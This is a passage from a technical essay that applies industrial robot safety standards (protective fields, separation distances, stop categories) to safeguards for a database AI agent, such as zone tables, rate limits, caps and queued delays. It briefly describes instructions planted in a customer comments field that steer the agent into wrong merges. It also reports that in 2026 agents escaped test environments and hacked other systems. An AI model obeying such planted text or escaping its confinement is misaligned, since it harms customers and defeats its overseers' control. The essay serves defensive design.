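- **Vector:** the routes by which harm can enter or spread, such as training data, inputs, software and interfaces.
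- **Protected characteristics:** age, language, ethnic origin and others.
- **Assets:** what the organisation has to protect, including data, computing power and money.

For the database agent, the fourth category reveals a risk that the earlier analysis missed. With birth dates spread as in that analysis, a customer who shares a name with nine others has a 0.04% chance of also sharing a birth date with one of them. For a customer who shares a name with 99 others, the chance is 0.45%, eleven times as high. Names are much more concentrated in some ethnic groups than in others, so a rule that merges on name and birth date would harm those groups more often, which is easy to overlook when considering only the average customer.

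The taxonomy is useful for finding hazards but less useful for setting limits, because it contains no equivalent of "0.5 m" or "0.3 m/s". A gateway can't use the category "manufacturing and commerce" to decide whether to allow an agent's next merge. Khlaaf meant the categories as a baseline for others to refine, so this is more a gap in the method than a mistake. Someone still has to set specific limits for agents, as Annex A does for trucks.

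### Learning the limits from data

If experts can't write down all the conditions in advance, perhaps records of past operation can supply them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. It treats each recorded situation as a point, with one coordinate for each condition, such as altitude or speed. Around each point it places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. To judge a new situation, it combines the values *a* from all *N* points:

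affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Two nearby points that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A situation belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The developers choose the threshold by holding back some valid recorded situations and deciding what share of them they are willing to exclude by mistake.

The team tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system under development, whose true ODD they already knew. More than 99% of the test situations that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with a threshold designed to exclude 10% of valid recorded situations, it accepted only 59% of the valid test situations for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part. The recorded data did not cover large parts of the domain. A robot with such an ODD would be cautious and stop often.

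Known bad examples help the new method reject forbidden points. In a test with one region marked as forbidden, simply drawing an outline around all the data wrongly accepted 55% of held-out points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2% without examples of forbidden points and 0.55% with them.

The main objection, which Christensen and colleagues raise themselves, is that the result reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. Unsafe situations that appear in the records remain inside the ODD. If a company's clerks have merged customers on name and birth date for years, a method like this would treat such merges as normal. The researchers recommend using their ODD as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgment, which seems right. For an agent, it would probably work best as an alarm for unfamiliar situations. Applying the method to customer records would also be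 difficult because they are mostly text, and distance is much harder to define between two comments than between two altitudes.

### A zone table for the database agent

The company with the customer database could instead write its own version of Annex A. Its "floor" would be the systems the agent can reach, and each zone would tie the agent's permissions to the checks in force there. The figures below are illustrative.

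| Zone | What must be in place | What the agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Invented customers, and no connection to live systems | Search, update, merge and delete | A computing budget |
| Live read | A read-only account | Search names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers | No access to purchases or payment details |
| Live write, all checks working | The gateway compares tax numbers, the database keeps both original records, and no billing run is under way | Update and merge | 50 changes an hour |
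| Live write, a check not working | An employee is available | Propose a change, which the employee accepts or rejects | One at a time |
| Outside systems | An employee reads every message | Draft an email to a customer | The agent cannot send it |

The test copy is a confined zone with no real customers in it, so the agent can work at any speed and make mistakes freely. The customer records must be invented and the copy must have no working email connection, or the agent could email real people about a test.

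Outside systems are like the public zones that ISO 3691-4 excludes, because the customers who receive the emails have had no training. In the table, a person therefore stands between the agent and the public.

Both rows for live writing follow the pair in Annex A, in which the same place gets a stricter limit when a protective function is off. But an agent needs a different kind of limit. A robot at a fifth of its speed hits someone with a twenty-fifth of the energy, whereas an agent at a fifth of its speed makes fewer wrong merges per hour, but each one does just as much damage. Slowing the agent down is therefore not enough when a check fails, so the table requires an employee to make the decision. The gateway also has to detect that a check has failed, and it should treat a check that has stopped reporting as one that isn't working.

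The limit of 50 merges an hour is based on how many an employee can review, at about a minute each. At that rate, a table with 10,000 duplicates takes 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. A company that finds this too slow could justify a higher limit with a better check, much as a warehouse can for a restricted zone. The merge limit has a weaker basis than the robot's limits, because nobody has measured how many wrong merges a tired employee misses.

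Database owners have site preparation to do as well. Suppose an employee once wrote "twin brother, same birthday, do not merge" in the comments field of a customer's record. A gateway that compares only tax numbers won't detect this warning, just as a low scanner won't detect a high shelf. The remedy is also similar. Before the agent starts, someone adds a "do not merge" column for the gateway to check, then copies such warnings into it. Staff also need to know that the agent is running and whom to tell about a wrong match.

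### Agents with a command line

The table is feasible because the agent has only a few tools, each of which fits a zone. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls such an agent "domain-specific" because it has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. General-purpose agents, such as Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, can edit files, run commands and use the internet.

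When an agent can use a command line, the choice of tool no longer shows which zone the agent is acting in. With one command, it could read the customer table and upload it to a website, which takes it from live reading to outside systems. The tool's name is useless for judging the call, since it is always "run a command". The text of the command is a better guide but still unreliable, because the command may start a script that the agent wrote an hour earlier.

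The boundary therefore has to go around the computer where the commands run, just as safety in a confined zone for trucks depends mostly on the fence. The agent's reach depends on which accounts exist on that computer and which network connections lead out of it. A general-purpose agent could have a full command line in the test copy, with no connection to anything else, and use it to write a program for finding duplicates. An employee would then review the program before it ran on live data. This gives up much of the convenience that makes general-purpose agents attractive, but the company can use one without having to predict everything it might do.

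Software isolation has to withstand more than a warehouse fence, which mainly keeps people out. The worst a robot normally does to a barrier is run into it or drive through a gap, but an AI agent may try many ways around an obstacle, and that persistence is part of what makes it good at its job. In 2026, agents got out of test environments at both Anthropic and OpenAI and hacked other systems, the companies disclosed. A company that relies on isolation should therefore have someone attack it from the inside, with tools at least as good as the agent's, before treating a test copy as confined.

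### Instructions hidden in the data

Zones limit what an agent can do in each place, but text it reads in one zone can affect what it does in another. If a customer plants a merge request in a comments box, the agent reads it in the live read zone, where it can't change anything, and then acts on it in the live write zone, where it can. The agent stays within its permissions at each step. The pallet robot doesn't have this problem, because a note stuck to a shelf doesn't change its destination.

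One answer is to make permission depend on what the agent has read as well as where it is. After the agent reads any text that an outsider wrote, the gateway could apply the stricter write row for the rest of that session, so that an employee has to approve each change. This resembles the rule from Doshi and colleagues that anything derived from private data stays private. But if most customer records have comments, the agent would spend nearly all its time waiting for approval.

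Hiding the comments from the agent takes less work and is more reliable, and the live read row already does this by listing only four kinds of data. But the agent then can't see the employee's note about the twin brother, which makes the "do not merge" column more important. The remaining fields aren't entirely safe either, since a customer can type a sentence into the street address box. A gateway can reject most such entries by their length or format.

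An agent whose job is to read letters or emails has to see their text, so it is better to give it no write access or to require employee approval by default.

### Credentials that reach too far

The table lists what the agent should be able to reach, but its credentials may let it reach more. An administrator in a hurry might give the agent an existing account that also has access to invoices, or leave a password that grants broader permissions in a file the agent can read.

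A company might also tell the agent in its instructions that it is working in the test copy, when a wrong setting has connected it to the live database. Omron warns about the same failure in robots, where the forbidden area is on the map but the robot's estimate of its position is wrong. A separate password for each zone works like the physical barrier. If the live database doesn't accept the test password, the agent gets an error instead of deleting real customer records.

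An assessor can check much of this directly. Most databases can list what an account may do, and the assessor can log in with the agent's credentials and attempt each forbidden action. These checks are nearly as objective as measuring the gap beside a robot's path. They are also worth repeating, because an account's permissions are easier to change than the walls around a robot.

The list of permissions doesn't show what other programs do in response to a change. Suppose the billing program automatically mails a letter whenever a customer's address changes. An agent with no access to outside systems still causes a letter to go to someone's home each time it updates an address. If the address is wrong, a stranger may open the letter. The people who draw up the zone table have to trace each permitted change through every program that reacts to it, and classify the change by how far its effects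 can reach. An address update here belongs in the zone for outside systems, and an employee should see it before the letter goes out.

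## Speed and separation: how far away is far enough

Zones limit a robot's speed in each part of a site, but a robot that keeps to the limit can still hit someone if it detects them too late. Engineers therefore calculate a protective separation distance, the shortest distance from a person at which the robot can still stop in time. There are several formulas for this distance, and for the pallet robot the longest result is more than twice the shortest. Nearly all of the difference comes from one assumption about what the person does.

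### A machine that stays in one place

The simplest case is a press behind a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the press when a hand interrupts one. The curtain has to be far enough away for the press to stop before the hand reaches it. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the type B standard on positioning safeguards, gave this formula:

S = K × T + C

*S* is the distance from the curtain to the danger. *K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can get past the curtain before a beam detects it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives *K* as 2,000 mm/s for a hand or arm and 1,600 mm/s for someone walking. If the faster speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with the slower one, as long as the final distance is at least 500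 mm.

For a light curtain, *C* depends on the spacing of the beams. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses *C* = 8 × (*d* − 14), where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. Suppose *d* is 30 mm and the press stops within 0.25 s. Then *C* is 128 mm, and the faster approach speed gives a distance of 500 + 128 = 628 mm. Because this is above 500 mm, the engineer can use the walking speed instead and put the curtain 528 mm away.

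The third edition of ISO 13855, from November 2024, replaces *C* with two terms:

S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> covers reaching over, through or under the safeguard, and *Z* covers measurement errors and other features of the application. A small difference in sensor resolution can greatly change the required distance. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives the example of a camera system that guards a robot and has a total response time of 0.3 s. People must stay 973 mm away if the system can detect objects of 55 mm, but 1,450 mm away if it can detect only objects of 70 mm. The coarser system needs more distance because it can miss a whole outstretched arm, while the finer one reliably detects an upper arm and so can miss only a forearm and hand.

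*T* has to be a worst case, so engineers who measure it on a new machine take the highest of ten measurements. The approach speeds are less cautious, since ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over.

### When the machine moves too

If the machine is moving, the gap can close from both sides. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, deals with this by adding six distances. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set them out as follows:

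S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

For the pallet robot, we assume that it brakes at 1 m/s², so it takes 1.5 s to stop from 1.5 m/s. We also assume that the scanner and control system take 0.18 s to respond, that worn brakes add 10% to the braking distance, and that the last three terms total 0.15 m.

| Term | Meaning | Pallet robot |
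|---|---|---|
| S<sub>h</sub> | How far the person walks while the robot responds and brakes | 1.6 × (0.18 + 1.5) = 2.69 m |
| S<sub>r</sub> | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.27 m |
| S<sub>s</sub> | Braking distance, with 10% extra | 1.125 × 1.1 = 1.24 m |
| C | How far part of a body can enter the field undetected | 0.15 m for these three together |
| Z<sub>d</sub> | Error in the measured position of the person | |
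| Z<sub>r</sub> | Error in the measured position of the robot | |
| **S<sub>p</sub>** | **Protective separation distance** | **4.35 m** |

The person's own walking accounts for more than 60% of the total.

The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a formula of its own for mobile machines, which adds a term S<sub>M</sub> for the movement of the hazard. Pilz gives it as:

S<sub>M</sub> = v<sub>0</sub> × T − (d/2) × t<sub>m</sub>² + (a/2) × t<sub>SRP/CS</sub>²

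The first part is how far the robot would go in the total time *T* if it never slowed from its starting speed v<sub>0</sub>. The second subtracts the distance saved by braking at a rate *d* for a time t<sub>m</sub>. The third adds any distance gained by accelerating at a rate *a* while the robot's control system responds. At a steady speed *a* is zero, so S<sub>M</sub> is 1.5 × 1.68 − 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.395 m. With 2.69 m for the person and 0.26 m for the margins, the total is again 4.35 m. Neither calculation includes the reach of someone leaning over the scanner's field with an outstretched arm, which according to DGUV can add another 1.2 m.

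ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), is still valid but is marked for revision and being phased out. Most of its requirements are already in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-2, which also has a binding annex on separation distance.

None of these formulas settles the distance for the pallet robot. ISO 13855 itself directs designers to use the distance from the type C standard if there is one. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 only requires the truck to stop for a person standing still, who adds nothing to S<sub>h</sub>.

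### The protective field on a mobile robot

In practice, the engineer who sets up a mobile robot has to decide how far ahead its protective field should reach. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for a German maker's safety laser scanner, gives this formula for the length of the field:

S<sub>L</sub> = S<sub>A</sub> + TZ + Z<sub>R</sub> + Z<sub>F</sub> + Z<sub>B</sub>

S<sub>A</sub> is the stopping distance, which consists of the braking distance and the distance the robot covers while its scanner and control system respond. The other terms are supplements:

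- **TZ** is the scanner's measuring tolerance.
- **Z<sub>R</sub>** is 350 mm if there is a retroreflector, a surface that sends light straight back to its source, within 6 m of the field.
- **Z<sub>F</sub>** protects feet. The scanner detects a leg above the foot, so a low vehicle could injure the toes of someone whose leg it never reaches. The flat rate is 150 mm for vehicles with less than 120 mm of ground clearance.
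- **Z<sub>B</sub>** allows for brakes that lose force over time.

With the same assumptions as before, the pallet robot needs these fields at its full speed and at the 0.3 m/s that applies when its detection is muted elsewhere on the site:

| | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the 0.18 s response | 0.270 m | 0.054 m |
| Braking at 1 m/s² | 1.125 m | 0.045 m |
| 10% extra for worn brakes | 0.113 m | 0.005 m |
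| Fixed supplements | 0.150 m | 0.150 m |
| **Field length** | **1.66 m** | **0.25 m** |

At a fifth of the speed, the braking distance falls to a twenty-fifth, but the protective field shrinks only to about a seventh because the supplements added to it don't change with speed.

Ordinary features of a warehouse can change the result. A reflective marker near the aisle lengthens the field to 2.01 m. A wet floor that halves the braking force lengthens it to 2.90 m, and according to the manual, engineers should use the braking distance for such conditions if the floor might be slippery. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) explains that, by default, a scanner has to detect an object in two successive scans before it triggers a stop. In a dusty hall, the engineer may require more scans so that the robot doesn't stop for a speck of dirt.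 If each scan takes 0.04 s, two more add 12 cm to the field.

A field much longer than the formula requires adds a safety margin, but it also stops the robot for people who pass through the field without going near the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the same conflict for robot arms. People enter a small field less often, but the machine then has to brake harder or move more slowly. Braking at 2 m/s² would shorten the pallet robot's field to 1.04 m, but it might also tip a tall load onto the person in front of the robot.

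### Does the person stand still?

The 1.66 m field is 2.69 m shorter than the protective separation distance because it does not account for the person walking. The calculations in SICK's manual use only the vehicle's speed, assuming that "the person recognizes the danger and stands still".

There is a good practical reason for this. If the robot kept its field of 1.66 m but had to allow for someone walking towards it, it would have to drive more slowly. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the separation formula to give the highest permitted speed:

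v = √(v<sub>h</sub>² + (a × T<sub>r</sub>)² + 2a × (S − C)) − a × T<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>h</sub>

Here v<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed, *a* the robot's braking rate, T<sub>r</sub> its response time, *S* the available distance and *C* the measurement margin. For the pallet robot, the formula gives a speed of about 0.6 m/s. At that speed, a trip along a 50-metre aisle would take 83 seconds instead of 33, even when the aisle was empty.

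But suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while reading a message, and the robot brakes as designed from the moment the worker enters the field. They collide 0.56 s later, when the robot is still moving at 1.12 m/s and has 630 joules of kinetic energy, more than half of what it started with. To avoid the collision, the worker would have to stop within 26 cm of entering the field, which leaves 0.16 s, and few people react that fast. So the assumption only holds for people who have noticed the robot before its scanner detects them.

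Someone who steps into the path from the side and then freezes is also in trouble, depending on how close the robot is:

| Distance ahead of the robot | Speed at impact | Energy at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m or more | The robot stops in time | None |
| 1.0 m | 0.89 m/s | 395 J |
| 0.5 m | 1.34 m/s | 895 J |
| 0.25 m | 1.5 m/s | 1,125 J |

At 0.25 m the robot hits the person before it has even begun to brake.

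*Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes tests of this on a real vehicle at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A winch pulled a sled carrying a test object across the vehicle's path, inside the two-metre zone where its scanner triggers a stop. In the emergency-braking trials, the vehicle always stopped beyond the object's path, so it would have hit a person standing there. It had no mechanical brake and coasted in an emergency, though it stopped sooner when its controller braked it actively. The onboard position measurements were also off by half a metre on average. The trials are therefore weak evidence about how far a modern robot would overshoot, but they confirm that a working scanner doesn't prevent this kind of collision.

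The American standard for guided vehicles used to exempt vehicles in this situation. After the trials, its committee agreed to require that the vehicle at least lose energy before impact. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017) provides a way to check this. A technician pushes a cylinder about as thick as a lower leg into the path of the moving vehicle, next to a grid on the floor, and a video camera records where the vehicle slows down. The test is useful even though the vehicle is expected to hit the cylinder, because a robot that has slowed to 0.89 m/s carries about a third of its original energy.

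Other tests avoid the problem. In *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from the British farm robotics network ARRNet, the obstacle is either in the path from the start or appears five seconds before the robot would reach it. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would still be 7.5 m away when the obstacle appeared.

People also don't always want to keep clear. DGUV and its research institute had test subjects work beside a simulated robot in virtual reality. Some kept extra distance from the detection zone. Others, DGUV reports, optimised their routes and accepted that they would sometimes enter the zone, as long as this didn't slow their work much. The simulated robot was stationary, so the finding may not apply directly to mobile robots in an aisle, but experienced warehouse staff could easily learn that a mobile robot always stops for them, and begin cutting in front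 of it.

The standing-still assumption is reasonable in a long, well-lit aisle where trained staff can see the robot coming, but not at a blind corner. The formula does not distinguish between the two, so the site's planners have to supply the missing protection with a mirror, a warning light or a lower speed limit.

### The supplements people leave out

A correct formula also works only if users apply all of it. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) reports a study of scanners on transport vehicles, including vehicles approaching a fixed transfer station and trucks working in narrow aisles between high racks. Users often ignored the manufacturers' instructions about supplements or poorly understood how scanners work. DGUV doesn't give the number of sites, so it's unclear how common these problems were, and configuration software may have improved in the decade since.

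Leaving out the supplements is an easy mistake to make because the robot still passes a casual test. The pallet robot's field would be 1.395 m instead of 1.66 m, and with new brakes and a perfect measurement it would stop just short of a person. Once weaker brakes add 10% to the braking distance, the same robot is still moving at 0.45 m/s when it reaches the person, even though nobody has changed anything and every component still works within its specification.

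A certificate for the scanner doesn't help here, because the error is in a number the user entered. An assessor can find it only by recalculating the field for that robot on that floor.

### A stopping distance for the database agent

The database agent doesn't travel any distance, but it does keep working between the moment something goes wrong and the moment someone stops it. The following formula measures that overrun. It is an illustration, not part of any standard:

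records changed before a halt = call rate × (detection time + halt time) × records per call

Suppose the company moves the agent from merges to a job that seems less risky, correcting the format of postcodes. The company drops the limit of 50 changes an hour and lets the agent make five tool calls a second, each updating 100 records. A monitoring program reads the database's log every 10 seconds and takes up to 10 seconds to check the new entries. The gateway then takes up to 2 seconds to block further calls.

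If the agent starts to write wrong postcodes just after the monitor reads the log, nearly 10 seconds pass before the next reading. The check takes another 10 seconds and the halt takes 2, so the worst case is 22 seconds, in which the agent changes 5 × 22 × 100 = 11,000 records. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) found the same effect in a camera system that slows a robot arm when people come close. The delay was longest when a signal came just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. They point out that the separation formula needs this worst-case delay. A company that used its monitor's average delay would underestimate the overrun.

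Next, the company decides how many wrong records it can tolerate. An employee who needs a minute to repair each one can fix about 500 in a working day. Dividing 500 records by 22 seconds and by 100 records per call gives 0.227 calls a second, or one every 4.4 seconds.

Slowing the agent down is only one way to reduce the overrun, and not the best one:

| Setting | Records changed before a halt | Time for 200,000 records |
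|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 11,000 | 7 minutes |
| One call every 4.4 seconds | 500 | 2 hours 27 minutes |
| 10 records per call | 1,100 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 10 records per call, and detection within 2 seconds | 200 | 1 hour 7 minutes |

With the faster monitor in the last row, the company gets a smaller overrun and a quicker job than in the second row. Similarly, a faster scanner lets a robot drive at the same speed with a shorter field.

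The halt time also needs measuring. Taking the highest of ten measurements, as is done for a press, is risky for software. If one halt in 20 takes a minute because the gateway is busy, ten trials have a 60% chance of missing the delay. A test program can easily trigger a thousand halts, so there is little reason to stop at ten.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Software is easier in one respect, because the agent's formula has no braking term. A robot's braking distance quadruples when its speed doubles, but the number of records an agent changes grows only in proportion to the number of calls it makes.

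The number of records per call is a bigger problem. A robot's speed can't jump from 1.5 m/s to 3,000 m/s, but a database command meant for 100 records can affect 200,000 if the agent leaves out a condition. Limiting the agent to one call every 4.4 seconds doesn't help if the first call empties the table. The gateway therefore has to limit how many records each call can affect. It can run the command as a transaction, a provisional change that the database can still cancel, and count the affected records. If there are more than 100, it cancels the change.

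Detection is less dependable too. A scanner detects a leg whether or not the robot has made a mistake, whereas the monitor has to identify which changes are wrong. It can check a postcode against the post office's list, but a wrong merge may look normal until a customer phones weeks later. At one call every 4.4 seconds, the agent gets through the whole table in under two and a half hours, so the 500-record budget offers no protection against any mistake that takes longer than that to notice.

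The budget also gives every record the same weight. Five hundred badly formatted postcodes take a day to fix, but a single record that reveals a woman's new address to a violent former husband could lead to her death. Robot separation can be set in metres because the same distance protects every worker from the same moving mass, but no comparable unit covers a misdirected bill, a deleted debt and a leaked address.

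The company can at least set different budgets for different kinds of data. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose something similar for robot arms, which normally slow down for an approaching vehicle just as they do for a person. With a sensor that can tell the two apart, the arm could keep a smaller distance from vehicles, where a collision costs only money. A pressure-sensitive floor can't distinguish them by weight alone, because a loaded worker's foot and a light vehicle's wheel can both press down with 50 to 60 kg. They chose thermal cameras instead. Kinds of data are easier to tell apart at the database gateway because the columns have names. The gateway could allow 500 unreviewed changes to postcode formats, 20 to phone numbers and none to the addresses of customers who have asked for confidentiality. Someone still has to choose those numbers, and they can't be confirmed by a physical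 measurement such as a braking test.

### Rate limits, caps and delays

An administrator can use the overrun formula to set a rate limit, which restricts how much an agent may do in a given period. The length of that period matters. One call every 4.4 seconds is 818 calls an hour, but if the administrator enters "818 calls per hour" in the gateway's settings, an agent could make five calls a second for almost three minutes before reaching the limit. If the monitor took the worst-case 22 seconds to stop it, the agent would already have changed 11,000 records, as many as with no limit at all. The limit has to apply over that worst-case delay, allowing no more than 500 records in *any* 22-second period.

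The limit also has to apply to the whole customer table, not to each agent separately. If the company runs ten copies of the agent to finish sooner, and each has its own allowance, 5,000 records can change before a halt. An agent that can start other agents might create the extra copies itself, without anyone deciding that it should.

A cap restricts the total number of changes instead of the rate. The agent stops after a fixed number and waits until an employee has reviewed its work. Unlike a rate limit, a cap limits the damage even if the monitor detects nothing. With a cap of 5,000 changes, the employee might check a random sample of 300 from each batch. If 1% of the changes are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. A cap with sampling therefore works well against an agent that has misunderstood its task, but poorly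 against rare mistakes.

Caps suit payment agents best, since money already provides a common unit. A limit of €2,000 a day restricts the direct loss whether the agent makes one bad payment or forty, even if nobody knows what went wrong. The limit has to cover the daily total as well as each payment, or the agent could get around it by splitting a large invoice into small ones. It does not limit indirect harm, such as a family losing its insurance over a missed payment of €50.

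A delay is the closest software equivalent of a protective field. The field works by giving the robot time to stop, and a gateway can create that time directly by holding each change in a queue before it takes effect. The condition is simple:

delay > detection time + halt time

If each change is held for 25 seconds and the monitor needs at most 22 to stop it, the monitor can stop a wrong postcode before it reaches the database. The agent can still make five calls a second, because the queue delays each change without reducing the number of changes per minute. Even a single call that deletes every customer would wait in the queue, where the monitor could find it. For changes that a monitor can check reliably, a delay is clearly better than a rate limit.

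The delay takes some engineering to get right. During those 25 seconds the agent's searches still return the old postcodes, so it may try to correct them again unless the gateway also shows it the pending changes. If an employee edits a record while a change to it is waiting, the gateway has to detect the edit and discard the agent's change, which would otherwise overwrite the employee's correction.

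A longer delay can give people time to check the changes. The company could hold address changes overnight and send each customer a message at the old address, so that they can object to a wrong change before the first bill goes astray. But some customers will not read the message in time, and some who have just moved will miss a delivery because their correct address is still on hold. A worker in the aisle can see the robot slow down and decide whether to step aside, while the customer has to rely on the company's guess about how long the delay should be.

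## Stopping: when standing still is safe and when it is not

The time a protective field or a queue provides helps only if the system is less dangerous once it has stopped. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm. The pallet robot is usually in a safe state when it stands still in the aisle. A database agent that stops in the middle of a job may leave the company worse off than if it had finished.

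### Kinds of stop

Robots stop for different reasons, and the rules depend on the reason:

- A **normal stop** ends the work. The robot comes to a standstill and its motors then lose power.
- An **operational stop** is a pause, for example while the robot waits for a pallet. The motors keep their power, so the control system has to monitor the standstill and maintain it.
- A **protective stop** happens when a safeguard triggers, such as the scanner detecting a leg. The robot keeps its place in the task so that it can carry on afterwards.
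- An **emergency stop** happens when a person presses a button. It overrides everything else the robot is doing, but it can't replace the scanner, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time.

ISO (2023) added a definition of the operational stop to the current edition of ISO 3691-4. According to Pilz, that edition also limits the distance between emergency stop devices.

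IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

| Category | What happens | Pallet robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut at once | The mechanical brakes clamp |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | The motors slow the robot, then the brakes clamp |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The motors hold the robot still |

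An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 relies on the fewest parts. In many vehicles, springs apply the brakes and electricity holds them off, so cutting the power is enough to stop the vehicle. A vehicle without such brakes would coast, as the American test vehicle did.

Category 1 allows gentler braking but needs a working controller. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power whether or not the controller is working. But if the pallet robot's timer is set to 2 seconds and the controller fails to brake at all, the robot travels 3 metres before the mechanical brakes engage.

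### Starting again

Under the Machinery Directive, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stoppage if this doesn't create a hazard. After an emergency stop, someone has to reset the emergency stop device by hand. The reset must only allow a restart, not trigger one, so a person has to start the robot separately.

Automatic restart matters a great deal for productivity. If people step into the robot's path 60 times a day and an employee needs two minutes to restart it each time, the robot loses two hours of work. But someone can be in danger even when the protective field is empty. A worker who climbs onto the stopped robot to straighten a box has left the scanner's field, and the robot could drive off with them. Pilz therefore includes when and how the robot restarts automatically in the risk assessment.

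### When a stopped robot is still dangerous

Stopping works well for a wheeled robot because its main danger is its motion. Once it stops, it has no kinetic energy and needs no power or software to stay still, so it can wait all weekend for a technician.

The load is one exception. Pilz lists its stability in "hard" safety stops among the hazards to assess. A load starts to tip when the braking rate exceeds

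g × (half the depth of its base) / (height of its centre of gravity)

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². A stack of boxes 0.4 m deep, with its centre of gravity 1.2 m above the platform, starts to tip at about 1.6 m/s². Braking at 1 m/s² leaves it upright, but braking at 2 m/s² doesn't. The engineer can strap the load down, lower it, or brake more gently and accept a longer stopping distance.

Pilz also warns against letting a robot stop at an emergency exit. Cutting the robot's power makes the obstruction worse, because a one-tonne robot with its brakes clamped is very hard to push aside. A protective stop can happen anywhere on the route, so programming the robot not to park at exits isn't enough. The dependable solution is to keep the route away from them.

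### Robots that fall over

A legged robot needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop may make it fall and cause the accident the stop was supposed to prevent. A 70 kg robot whose centre of gravity drops by 0.8 m would release about 550 joules, roughly half the energy of the pallet robot at full speed, even if it fell from a standstill.

One solution is to sit the robot down before cutting its power, which amounts to a category 1 stop. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes Digit 5, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics that monitors for people and then avoids them, stops or sits down. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner.

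Sitting takes time. If a robot 1.7 m tall needs 2 seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. The robot has to start sitting while the person is at least 4.9 m away to finish before they come within 1.7 m, where it could fall on them. At a blind corner, the robot may not detect the person that early. Standing still under power is quicker, but then safety depends on the balance controller for as long as the person is nearby.

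No published ISO safety standard covers these machines in industry. In its proposal for one, ISO notes that the standards for driverless trucks exclude them and the standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for robots on legs or wheels that "could become unstable in the absence of power". By June 2026, the draft had reached ISO's committee stage, where members comment on the text. It covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a later Part 2 will cover installation. DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Germany.

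*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, so the standard is unlikely to be published before mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers. This makes sense for stopping, because a requirement to cut the power would be wrong for a robot that has to sit down first.

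### Four ways to stop an agent

Stopping an agent may mean any of four things: ending its process (the running program), revoking its credentials, completing or undoing its current transaction, or repairing effects it has already had outside the system.

Suppose the database agent is moving the company's 200,000 customer records to a new table in batches of 1,000. Each batch is one transaction that copies the records to the new table and deletes them from the old one. An employee halts the agent during batch 101, after it has copied 400 of that batch's records.

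| Act | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | The agent makes no more tool calls | The database may still be executing the last command |
| Revoke the credentials | Neither the agent nor any copy of it can log in again | Sessions that are already open may continue |
| Undo the transaction | All 1,000 records of batch 101 are back in the old table | The first 100 batches are in the new table |
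| Repair outside effects | Customers get corrections | Nobody can take back what they have read |

After the first three acts the agent has stopped completely, and each record is intact. But half the customer records are in the old table and half are in the new one. If the billing program reads only the old table, 100,000 customers get no bill that night. Like the robot at the emergency exit, the stopped migration causes more harm the longer it stays stopped.

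Moving the records back could cause further trouble. Suppose the agent also corrected 3,000 addresses, and the billing program automatically mailed a letter for each change. Restoring the old addresses would trigger another 3,000 letters, this time to addresses that are probably wrong, so someone has to turn off the automatic mailing first.

The company could run the whole migration as one transaction, which the database would undo after a halt. But at two seconds per batch, that could lock employees out of the records for nearly seven minutes, which may be fine at night. A transaction also can't undo every command, since some databases, including MySQL, make changes to a table's structure permanent immediately.

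A better design copies every record to the new table and leaves the old one complete and in use. The agent also copies over any edits that staff make in the meantime, and the company then switches all its programs to the new table in one step. This design gives the migration a safe state, because the agent can halt at any moment before the switch and leave a working system.

### A controlled stop for software

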